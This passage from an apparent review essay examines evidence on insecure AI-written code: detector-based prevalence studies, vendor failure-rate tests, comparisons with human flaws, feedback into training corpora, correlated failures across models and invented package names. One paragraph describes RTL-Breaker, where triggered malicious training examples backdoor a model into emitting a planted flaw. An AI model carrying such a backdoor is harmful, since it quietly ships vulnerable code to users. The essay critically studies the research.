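| Country | AI-written share of new Python functions |
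|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

The figures cover public Python code and include both new functions and ones that programmers substantially rewrote. They predate most of the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so current shares are presumably much higher. The classifier's AI-written training examples came from three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so it may be worse at recognising code from newer models.

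AI's share was 37% among less experienced programmers and 27% among experienced ones. This could matter for security if beginners are less likely to notice a flaw, but the study did not examine that.

### "AI Code in the Wild"

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied security directly in *AI Code in the Wild*. They collected file changes from January 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They then used a detector to classify each piece of code as written by AI or by a person.

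The most relevant finding, reported in the abstract, is that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects. The abstract suggests that shared models spread them. If this is right, it would be some of the most direct evidence that models spread insecure patterns. But the paper gives no figures for how many templates there were, how similar they were or how many projects contained them. Matching code in unrelated projects would not identify the cause either, since the Node.js file server spread through hundreds of projects by ordinary copying.

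The detector is a bigger problem. It combines five existing tools for detecting AI-written text, and it classified 72% of files correctly on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files. Its precision and recall were also about 72%, which implies it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human files.

The reported AI shares range from 25% of Java files to 45% of TypeScript files. If the detector's error rates were the same on these files as on the test set, it would flag about 29% of them even if people had written them all. Applying Daniotti and colleagues' correction gives about 39% for TypeScript and a negative share for Java, which is impossible, so the error rates must differ between the test set and the real files.

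That is not surprising, because all the human files in the test set date from 2008 to 2010. Programming languages and styles have changed a lot since then, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes modern human code for AI code.

The results over time are also hard to believe. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that AI contributed 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT only came out that November. Complexity Science Hub gives about 5% for the US in the same year. The two studies cover different projects and languages, but those differences can hardly explain the gap. Many of the 2022 detections were probably false positives.

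These errors also affect the security results. AI-written code accounts for less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities in every language studied, but for 43% of those involving password hashes that are too easy to crack (CWE-916). That would fit the weak hashing described earlier. But CVE-linked code may be unusual in ways that affect the detector, and password code could often be written in a style that the detector associates with AI. The paper is also inconsistent about repairs. It reports in one part that AI introduced more vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language, and in another that AI's repair rate was consistently higher than its introduction rate in 2022.

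Researchers can identify AI-written code without a detector when programmers credit it to AI. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and analysed 7,703 files with CodeQL. They found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of the files. Between 16% and 19% of Python files had at least one, depending on the AI tool.

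Programmers who credit an assistant may also not be typical of those who use one, and the study counted all code after the comment as AI-written, even though a person could have written some of it. The files are from February 2024 or earlier, and most came from ChatGPT. But the study shows that AI-written code with apparent flaws was already in public repositories by then.

### Does insecure AI code feed back into training?

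*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) lists feedback loops in the training of future models among the risks of AI-written code. A model could write insecure code, a later model could train on it and write more, and the problem could grow with each generation. For this to happen, insecure AI-written code has to enter public repositories, survive review and end up in a training corpus. It must also make up enough of the relevant examples there to change what the next model writes.

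The strongest evidence is that AI-written code enters repositories. Daniotti and colleagues measured how much AI-written code there is, and Schreiber and Tippe found apparent weaknesses in about 12% of the files they checked. Neither study shows whether the AI-written code was worse than human code for the same tasks.

Some of this code passes review or is never reviewed. Schreiber and Tippe searched only the default branches of repositories, where programmers normally keep finished work. Most projects in the study of copied vulnerabilities had a single author, so there was often nobody else to check the code.

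Xu and colleagues suggest that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit their code. They point out that the SafeCoder team obtained only 465 examples from 145 million commits. This is weak evidence, because the team kept only fixes that matched certain keywords and that CodeQL could confirm. A better test would compare what an assistant suggested with what the programmer published, but none of these studies did that.

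Insecure AI-written code is likely to be collected for training, because The Stack v2 and v3 use the same kind of default branches that Schreiber and Tippe searched, and the crawl for version 3 ran until August 2025. It is less clear how much of that code remains after deduplication and other cleaning.

The hardest question is whether training corpora contain enough AI-written code to matter. AI's share of a corpus is smaller than its share of new code, because the corpus also includes older code. If a corpus contained equal amounts of code from each of the past ten years, and AI had written 30% of the code from the last two, AI's share of the corpus would be 6%. That share would be larger if the amount of public code had grown over the decade, and much larger in code for a task that programmers had only recently begun to need.

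For AI-written code to raise the insecure share, the model must also write insecure solutions more often than they appeared in its training data. If 60% of the existing solutions to a task are insecure and the model's solutions are insecure 60% of the time, adding them leaves the share at 60%. Low sampling temperatures can make the model write the insecure version more often, as explained earlier.

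A simple calculation shows how this might develop. Suppose a model learns the proportions in its corpus exactly and chooses between a safe and an insecure version at a temperature of 0.5. Some of its output then goes into the next corpus, and the rest of that corpus has the same mix as before:

new insecure share = (1 − a) × old insecure share + a × insecure share of the model's output

Here a is the AI-written share of the solutions in each new corpus. If 60% of the solutions are insecure at the start, the insecure share develops as follows:

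| | AI writes 10% of each corpus | AI writes 30% of each corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After one round | 61% | 63% |
| After three rounds | 63% | 70% |
| After five rounds | 65% | 79% |

The loop is slow when AI writes little of the corpus. It reinforces whichever version is more common, so it can improve security. If 40% of the solutions were insecure at the start, the share would fall after five rounds to 35% in the left column and 21% in the right column.

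The calculation leaves out several features of real training: programmers choose between suggestions, developers change their training methods, and a newer model may write safer code than expected from its training data. It therefore shows only that a feedback loop is possible and that its direction can depend on the task.

### How fixes and filters could break the loop

Repairing a fairly small share of the insecure code could stop the growth in this example. At the start, the model writes the insecure version 69% of the time, compared with 60% in its corpus. If reviewers repaired 14% of the insecure versions before publication, the model's contribution would be slightly safer than the existing code. To get the same result by deleting insecure versions, they would have to remove more than a third. Because programmers rarely update copied files, it is best to fix a flaw before anyone reuses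 the code.

A developer might instead try to remove all AI-written code from a corpus. Filtering with the detector from *AI Code in the Wild* would discard about 29% of the human-written files and keep 28% of the AI-written ones, if its error rates on the test set held. It would also remove safe AI-written code that could improve the corpus.

Checking code for security flaws makes more sense than guessing who wrote it. The retraining experiments described earlier suggest that removing flagged functions, whoever wrote them, can reduce insecure output. The same approach works for instruction sets and is easier there because they are small and the developer controls how they are made.

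*Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes one such pipeline. A language model receives MITRE's description and code examples for a weakness and writes new examples. The static analysers CodeQL and SonarQube check these, and a model then writes a request to match each piece of code. This avoids searching public repositories for examples of each weakness, but flaws that both analysers miss can still end up in the training data.

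Training on model-written code can make a model safer. Xu and colleagues collected insecure answers from a model, told the same model what was wrong with each one and had it write repairs. They kept the repairs that passed a static analyser and trained the model to prefer them. On their main test, the share of vulnerable code fell from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B, and neither model got worse at ordinary programming. The analyser and the test apparently come from the same project, so both may miss the same flaws.

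*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that some newer security datasets also explain why code is insecure and how the repair works. The explanations are meant to teach models more than a pattern to imitate, but they also need to be checked for errors.

Even a dataset made to teach security can contain insecure answers. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed* describes an audit of SecureCode, a security dataset, by the team that made it. The audit found that a handful of examples labelled "secure" did not fix the vulnerability they were meant to fix, and that many links to real security incidents were wrong. The team corrected or relabelled the links and removed the examples that taught the wrong lesson.

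## What studies of insecure AI-written code infer about training data

Most researchers who study insecure AI-written code look only at the output. They give a model a set of tasks, check its programs for flaws and report a failure rate. Many then blame the public code the model learned from, usually without having examined any of it.

### Early studies

The best-known failure rate comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete C and Python programs in 89 scenarios covering 18 weaknesses. About 40% of the completed programs were vulnerable.

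Pearce and colleagues chose scenarios in which a programmer could easily introduce a known weakness, so 40% is the failure rate on risky tasks, not the share of all Copilot's code that was vulnerable. The test covered only Copilot's output, so it could not show where the flaws came from. *Security of LLM-generated Code*, a later paper, asserts that unvetted code in the training data caused these vulnerabilities but does not test the claim.

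Asare, Nagappan and Asokan addressed the question more directly in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They took real vulnerabilities for which they had both the faulty code and the developers' fix, and compared Copilot's output with each version. According to He and colleagues, Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the fixed one.

That would be expected if Copilot had learned from public code, since the vulnerable version is older and programmers rarely update their copies. But a fix often adds a check, and a model that had seen neither version might leave the check out too. The comparison is also less unfavourable to Copilot than it sounds, because every case began with a person's mistake, so Copilot did better than the original programmer whenever it wrote the fixed version. *Security of LLM-generated Code* summarises the study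 as finding that models were about as secure as human developers.

In *How Secure Is AI-Generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) checked about 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62% of them vulnerable. Insecure code in shared training data could explain a high rate across nine models, but memory errors are also easy to make in C, for both people and models.

### Veracode's tests

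The security company Veracode has run the same test on more than 150 models. It checks the code with its own scanner, and because it sells code scanning, it benefits from alarming results.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes the 80 tasks, each a single function with a gap and a comment describing what the missing code should do. In one, a Python function opens a database, and the missing code should fetch every column of a given user's record. The model can insert the user's ID directly into the query or use a placeholder, and nothing in the task mentions security. The tasks cover four weaknesses in four languages, with five tasks for each combination.

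On average, the models completed 55% of the tasks securely. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives the same overall figure, with very different results for the four weaknesses:

| Weakness | Tasks completed securely |
|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography (CWE-327) | 86% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker can forge log entries | 13% |

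These four figures average 49%, not 55%, although each weakness has the same number of tasks. Veracode doesn't explain the gap, which might come from how it treats code that doesn't compile.

A model that got every cryptography and SQL task right and failed all the others would score 50%, so the mix of tasks explains much of why so many models score between 50% and 60%. Veracode attributes the poor results on two weaknesses mainly to missing context rather than training data. The model is given only one function, so it cannot determine which variables contain a visitor's input and need cleaning.

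Veracode's 2025 report tentatively attributes the lack of progress to training data. It hypothesizes that most models keep learning the same patterns because they train on essentially the same public code, which has changed little. The spring 2026 update lists training data as the first of four causes. It argues that the data contains thousands of SQL queries built by joining strings and far fewer with placeholders, and that models write whichever form is most common.

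Veracode's results don't fit that argument, because the models avoided SQL injection 82% of the time. Either safe queries are more common in the relevant training examples than Veracode assumes, or later training has made the models more likely to write them.

Veracode's explanation for Java is more promising. Models completed only 29% of the Java tasks securely, compared with 57–62% for the other languages, and Veracode suspects that they learned from Java code written before programmers knew about SQL injection. Comparing how often the Java and Python files in The Stack build queries by joining strings and how often they use parameterised queries would test this, but Veracode reports no such count.

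The October 2025 results also suggest that public code doesn't set a fixed limit on how secure a model's code can be. GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5 Mini 72%, while models from other developers scored between 49% and 59%. GPT-5-chat, which does not reason before it answers, scored 52%. If the GPT-5 models share most of their pretraining data, which seems likely but isn't publicly known, something other than that data must explain the gap between them. Veracode suggests that OpenAI trained its reasoning models on security tasks, or that the reasoning works like a code review.

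Improvement has been uneven since then. In the spring update, GPT-5.1 and 5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1, which had scored 59%, but GPT-5.5 scored closer to 70% in the later 2026 tests that CyberScoop reported. Veracode's 55% average covers every model it has tested since the series began, so it is a poor measure of the newest ones.

### "Broken by Default"

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a similar failure rate using a very different detector, made by Cobalt AI, the company they founded. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 500 programs for security-sensitive tasks such as managing memory and hashing passwords. The tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

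All seven models often reserved memory in C like this:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An integer usually takes four bytes, so the program multiplies n by four to calculate how much memory n integers need. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers that reach 2³² start again from zero. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which becomes 4. The program then reserves four bytes and tries to store more than a billion integers in them, overwriting other data. A safe version checks that n is small enough before multiplying.

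The tool finds such flaws using Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a mathematical condition, in this case that the product wraps around. Z3 produced such values for 1,055 findings, which Blain and Noiseux describe as formally proven to be exploitable.

That description is too strong. Z3 can pick any value of n, while in a real program n might never get near a billion. The calculation also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a typical 64-bit computer the program would do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and the value above would not wrap. Blain and Noiseux wrote attacks for seven selected flaws, and six worked, but a selected sample can't show how many of the other findings are real.

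Two further experiments used an earlier set of 50 requests and five models. In the first, telling the models to follow good security practice lowered the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. In the second, the models reviewed 89 of their own programs in which Z3 had confirmed a flaw, and recognised 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable.

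Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have learned about these flaws but don't apply what they learned when they write code. This may be right, and it would fit the file-server tests, in which models did better when asked to make finished code secure. But the review included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, the same score Mistral Large got.

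They state that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks overflow checks, so models have come to treat the unchecked line as correct. Their evidence is indirect. All the models tended to omit the check, and asking for security made almost no difference on memory tasks. They did not count checked and unchecked lines in any corpus, although the pattern is regular enough that a simple search of The Stack would give a reasonable estimate. The unchecked line is also the shortest way to write the operation, so a model might produce it even if checks were fairly common in its training data.

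### Why the rates differ so much

Published failure rates vary enormously, even among studies that use reasonable methods:

| Study | Code | Detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux, earlier set | 250 programs for security-sensitive tasks | Their own | 64.8% |
| Blain and Noiseux, earlier set | The same 250 programs | Semgrep and Bandit | 7.6% |
| Blain and Noiseux, main set | 3,500 programs for security-sensitive tasks | Their own | 55.8% |
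| Veracode, spring 2026 | 80 tasks with a safe and an unsafe solution | Its own | 45% |
| Pearce and colleagues | Programs for 89 risky scenarios | CodeQL | About 40% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 published files credited to AI | CodeQL | 12.1% |

The rate varied more than eightfold between detectors run on the same 250 programs. CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs in that set for which Z3 had found a value. Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL probably miss real overflows, while Cobalt's tool probably flags some code that nobody could attack.

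The tasks matter just as much, because most of these studies asked for code that is easy to get wrong, whereas Schreiber and Tippe took whatever programmers had published. Many of those files presumably do nothing that an attacker could exploit, and programmers may have fixed some flaws before publishing. But their figure could easily be too low. If CodeQL had the same precision and recall as in the earlier comparison with human reviewers (0.67 and 0.34), the true share would be about 24%.

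Several high rates also come from related tasks, so similar results from these studies are not fully independent. Other researchers turned Pearce and colleagues' scenarios into LLMSecEval, a collection of written requests, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* took its 81 Python requests from that collection.

Programming language is the other main reason. Blain and Noiseux's highest rates were for integer arithmetic (87%) and memory allocation (67%), where C leaves the checks to the programmer. Python manages memory itself, and its ordinary integers don't wrap around. But in Schreiber and Tippe's scan, about 9% of JavaScript files and 3–7% of TypeScript files had a weakness, roughly half the Python rate or less.

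A failure rate alone is poor evidence about training data. Changing the detector raised the rate from 7.6% to 64.8%, even though the models and their training data stayed the same.

### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

If models simply copied flaws from human code, their mix of weaknesses should look like the human one. Two studies compared them directly.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) examines how people and models fixed the same problems. It uses SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues paired with the changes that resolved them. For each of about 21,000 issues, Llama 3.3 received the description and the files the developers had changed, and rewrote those files.

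CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit scanned the code before and after each repair. A new flaw counted only if at least two of the three tools flagged the same file and a researcher confirmed the flaw by hand. Llama introduced 135 flaws, affecting 0.6% of the issues, and the developers introduced 12.

| Weakness | Llama 3.3 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 79 (59%) | 4 (33%) |
| Eval injection (CWE-95), running user input as code | 39 (29%) | 1 (8%) |
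| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 17 (13%) | 2 (17%) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 14 (10%) | 3 (25%) |

(The percentages are shares of all confirmed flaws in that column. One flaw can belong to several categories.)

Command injection is the most common flaw in both columns. Sajadi and colleagues describe eval injection and unsafe deserialisation as far more prominent in Llama's code. Their counts are much higher there, but unsafe deserialisation makes up a slightly larger share of the developers' flaws than of Llama's. The difference in eval injection could also be due to chance. Even if eval injection normally made up 29% of the developers' flaws, a sample of 12 flaws would contain one case or none about a tenth of the time.

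An earlier draft of the study, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, reported 185 flaws from Llama and 20 from developers, and described some of the most common AI weaknesses as almost entirely distinct from the human ones. That draft relied on agreement between the tools. The revised version adds the manual check, and its results no longer support such a sharp contrast.

The overall gap of 11 to 1 also calls for caution because the developers' changes were the final versions that their projects had accepted, while nobody reviewed or corrected Llama's. A newer model, GPT-5.4 nano, came much closer to the developers. On the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set, it introduced three flaws, compared with two for the developers and nine for Llama.

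Some of Llama's flaws clearly did not come from the code it was given. One issue called for stronger password hashing in a project that already used Argon2, but Llama switched to weaker methods, adding a new hasher based on SHA-256 and a password check that used MD5. It might have learned this from old tutorials, but the study cannot confirm that. Sajadi and colleagues suggest only that the weaknesses Llama shares with the developers may come from training on human code.

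Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, made a much larger comparison. They took 507,044 human-written functions from CodeSearchNet and compared them with versions that three models had written from the functions' descriptions. Semgrep flagged these shares:

| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% |
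| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% |

All three models did worse than people in both languages, although Qwen was very close in Python. The models' functions were at most about half as long as those written by people, which gave them fewer opportunities for mistakes.

Cotroneo and colleagues emphasise the differences between human and AI flaws, but their results also contain important similarities. In Python, command injection was the most common weakness for GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder. It appeared 13,419 times in GPT-3.5 Turbo's code and 2,243 times in the human code. The most common weakness for both people and Qwen was failing to check for unusual conditions (CWE-754). In Java, people and all three models had the same two most common weaknesses: writing sensitive information to logs and leaving debugging code in place.

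CodeSearchNet is public GitHub code, so the models may well have trained on some of these functions, yet they produced far more command injection than the human-written code contained. One possible reason is that a programmer can run a command safely by calling a helper function elsewhere in the project, while a model that sees only a description may build the command itself. Semgrep would flag the model's version but might not flag the call to the helper.

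Neither study shows that models produce insecure patterns that are absent from their training data. Sajadi and colleagues compared Llama's code with accepted fixes in popular Python projects, but a training corpus also contains tutorials and abandoned scripts, where eval and shell commands may be much more common than in those fixes.

A model trained only on human code could also have a different mix of weaknesses from that code, because sampling at a low temperature over-represents the more common version of a solution. The two studies are still evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that models repeat human flaws in the same proportions as people make them.

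### Ten papers that link training code to insecure output

He and colleagues searched their 114 papers for reported links between problems in training data and problems in output. They found ten papers that connect vulnerable training examples with insecure code, but they warn that such counts measure how much attention a link has received, not how strong it is.

Their review describes specific evidence for only three of the ten. The other seven can be sorted by their main design:

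| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experiment that changed the training data | *RTL-Breaker* |
| Corpus audit | Jahanshahi and Mockus |
| Output compared with known vulnerable and fixed code | Asare and colleagues |
| Tests of models or of tools that check their code | Pearce and colleagues; the 2021 paper on Codex; *CyberSecEval*; *DeVAIC*; a paper on invented functions and other hallucinations in code |
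| Studies of programmers using an assistant | Perry and colleagues; Sandoval and colleagues |

*RTL-Breaker* is the only one of the three studies that changed what a model learned. It added malicious examples, each with a trigger, to a training set of hardware designs, and the trained model produced the planted flaw when a request contained the trigger. This shows that a model can learn a flaw from its data. But an attacker designs such examples to be learned, while ordinary insecure code has no trigger and competes with safe versions of the same code.

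Jahanshahi and Mockus found vulnerable files in a corpus, but they did not test any model's output. Asare and colleagues tested a model's output without checking a corpus for vulnerable files. The results are compatible, but they don't link particular training files to particular flaws in the output.

The designs in the bottom two rows measure how models, tools or people behave, so most of these papers' claims about training data are probably conjecture. The studies of programmers give especially weak support for such claims. Even their main results are easy to misreport. Schreiber and Tippe say that Sandoval and colleagues found better security among programmers with an assistant, while *Security of LLM-generated Code* says that they found no significant difference.

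The Codex paper reports that, in tests for harmful content, Codex wrote comments with biases similar to those of GPT-3, an earlier general language model. Codex's developers did not find the same associations when they inspected comments in the GitHub code used for fine-tuning, so the bias may have come from the earlier model's training on ordinary text. An insecure habit could also come from somewhere other than the most obvious dataset, which is why it is worth checking the data.

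He and colleagues leave the retraining experiment by Improta and colleagues out of their list of ten papers, and instead cite it for the effect of retraining on syntax errors. The experiment is some of the best evidence that ordinary insecure training code affects what a model writes.

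## Whether different models share the same flaws, and why

Two models can have the same failure rate without sharing any flaws. Suppose each writes insecure code for 50 of the same 100 tasks. They might fail on the same 50 tasks, or each might fail only where the other succeeds. They might also make the same kind of mistake, such as SQL injection, but on different tasks. Their failures are correlated only if they fail on the same tasks more often than chance predicts.

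Most of the evidence so far concerns failure rates, such as Veracode's finding that many models score between 50% and 60%, or kinds of flaw. Correlation between models' failures matters to anyone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the second model helps less if it fails in the same places.

### Counting shared failures

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare the failures that two programs share with the number expected by chance. If both programs face T tests, and they fail F_i and F_j of them, the expected number of shared failures is

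E = F_i × F_j / T

The second program fails a fraction F_j/T of all the tests, so by chance it should fail about the same fraction of the tests that the first program fails. The researchers then express the gap between the observed number, O, and the expected one in standard deviations:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F_i × F_j × (T − F_i) × (T − F_j) / (T² × (T − 1))

Suppose two programs face 20 tests, one fails four, the other fails five, and they share three failures. The number of shared failures expected by chance is 4 × 5 / 20 = 1. The variance V is about 0.63, so the standard deviation is about 0.79, and the observed count is about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected one (Z ≈ 2.5). If each program's failures were spread at random across the tests, the two would share three or more only about 3% of the time.

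Because the formula takes the number of failures as given, two bad programs don't count as correlated just because they both fail often. If two models fail every test, which is the worst case for users, the method cannot detect any correlation, because complete overlap would be expected by chance. The method is informative only if the models get some of the tasks right.

The formula also assumes that all tests are equally hard, which can inflate Z when they are not. If two models failed at Veracode's average rate for each of its four weaknesses, with 20 tasks per weakness, and were otherwise independent, each would fail about 41 of the 80 tasks. The formula predicts 21 shared failures, but they would share about 31, because both would fail most of the log injection and cross-site scripting tasks. Z would be above 4 even though neither model's result on a particular task depended on the other's.

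Ghanem describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee that accounts for this. Let f(x) and g(x) be the chances that the first and second program fail on task x. If the failures are independent once the task is fixed, then

P(both fail) = average of f × average of g + Cov(f, g)

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. In the Veracode example, the product of the averages is 0.26 and the covariance is 0.12, so both models fail on the same 38% of tasks. A high Z therefore shows that the programs tend to fail on the same tasks, but the reason may only be that those tasks are hard.

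### Twelve models on the same contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues applied their method to 224 programming-contest problems, after removing those that were too easy or too hard to be informative. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed a set of three basic tests.

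Among the remaining programs with errors, the average Z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and about two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average rose to 3.39. Separating the two kinds of input removes some of the effect of difficulty, but tests within each group still vary in difficulty.

Programs from different models failed together much more than chance predicts. Programs from the same model shared even more failures, but their average Z was only 0.36 higher on ordinary inputs and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference.

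The researchers also measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works well if the versions rarely fail together. With three versions, voting achieved 0.43 of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. (For example, if independence would raise reliability from 88% to 93% and voting raised it to 90%, the figure would be 0.4.) When all three versions came from the same model, the figure was 0.27. Five versions did no better than three by this measure.

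Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 figure is puzzling because only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. The calculation may have left out the edge cases. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS.

They then read about 650 of the faulty programs, from 15 problems. For one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake because they used totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Counting shared test failures can therefore miss some shared mistakes. For another problem, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models did not make this mistake.

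### An experiment from 1986, repeated with coding agents

Programs that people write separately also tend to fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program in Pascal without communicating. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson tested all 27 versions on a million random inputs and found that versions failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

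In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They generated one program from the original specification for each of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The agents were Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 initial tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

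At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence (Z = 29). One mistake seems to explain most of the overlap. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that covers them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even when a small one would cover them.

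Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Different agents wrote the two programs in 87 of these matching pairs. Changing the language didn't prevent the problem. But all 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests never failed, so the mistake was common among the other agents but avoidable.

The researchers see voting as a success because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The average fell partly because one very poor program caused more than half of all failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. The researchers report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never gave a wrong majority answer. But 10,296 of these groups could not fail, because they included at least two of the 27 perfect programs. Of the other 7,000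 possible groups, only 1,548 (22%) never failed.

The students in the 1986 experiment had no shared training corpus like The Stack, but a common specification and similar courses were enough to produce correlated failures. A shared corpus therefore isn't necessary for correlation, although one could strengthen it. The repeat experiment doesn't settle whether a shared corpus did so for the models, because the specification has been public for decades and they may have trained on programs written for it, including faulty ones.

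Both AI experiments measured functional errors, meaning wrong or late answers, not security flaws. As the earlier SQL example showed, tests with ordinary input can miss security flaws. The results make correlated security flaws more plausible, but direct measurements are still needed.

### Security flaws in three assistants

The closest comparison for security is much smaller. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked each of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three Python scripts that an office worker might want. One script collects product prices from a website, one sends emails from a template, and one sorts new files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts for vulnerabilities.

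Merging duplicates left 17 classes of flaw. Nine appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two. For example, all three file sorters took the names of destination folders from a settings file without checking them, so anyone who could change that file could send documents elsewhere on the computer. This weakness, called path traversal, was also in the Node.js file server.

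The overlap is suggestive, but the method could have produced some of it. The researchers told Claude Code to list at most five problems per script, and it listed five every time, for a total of 45, so the assistants were bound to have similar totals. A single reviewer may also raise the same familiar concerns about any script that sends email. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and some were minor, such as unused code.

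The study also has too few tasks to test whether the assistants' flaws are correlated. It has only one script per assistant for each task, so it gives no estimate of how often an assistant would make a given mistake if asked again. If nearly every email script contains the same flaw, the three assistants would share it without having anything unusual in common.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the differences between models. The researchers had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,050 complete applications, such as online shops and blogging sites, and scanned them with CodeQL and Semgrep. Each model tended to repeat its own flaws. When the researchers reworded a request, between 12% and 36% of the distinct flaws appeared in more than one version, depending on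 the model. Between 42% and 59% of the flaws in one kind of application also appeared in other kinds written by the same model.

The researchers conclude that each model has a characteristic profile of recurring flaws. The charts differ from model to model, but the scores compare each model only with itself, so a flaw that one model repeats in every online shop it writes could be just as common in another model's shops. To find out how distinctive a profile is, the researchers would need to check how well it predicts another model's flaws.

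Models can share some flaws and still differ in how often they produce others. For example, two models can both omit the same check in file servers while one is much more likely to build database queries unsafely. The contest experiment found this combination. Versions from different models failed together more often than chance predicts, and versions from a single model did so even more often.

### Invented package names

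If models share mistakes because they learned them from the same data, they should be less likely to share mistakes that aren't in the data. Package names that models invent offer a rough test. A package is a library that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which is a security problem because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for people to install it.

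In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 205,474 different invented package names from 16 models. Of these names, 81% were each produced by only one model, even though several models came from the same families, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek, and presumably shared much of their training data. The models agreed on real package names much more often.

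Only 0.17% of the invented Python package names matched packages deleted in the preceding years, although the researchers had expected many to be former packages that the models had seen in old code. Another 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages, so some of the invented names were in the training data, but as JavaScript packages rather than Python ones.

The contrast between real and invented names would be consistent with shared data leading to shared output, but it could also arise because a real name is often the right answer, and any two competent models will agree on right answers. A fairer comparison would use wrong answers that are common in the data. The library versions discussed earlier come close, since nearly all the models chose the same vulnerable release of `requests`, while only a few shared a nonexistent version of OpenCV. However, a library has a limited number of releases,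 whereas a model can invent any name.

The 81% figure also gives equal weight to names that appeared once and names that appeared hundreds of times. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models and found 2,282 invented names. All five models produced 104 of these names, which make up under 5% of the total but account for about 42% of all the times a model used an invented name. The names that users see most often are therefore largely shared, even though most invented names may be peculiar to one model.

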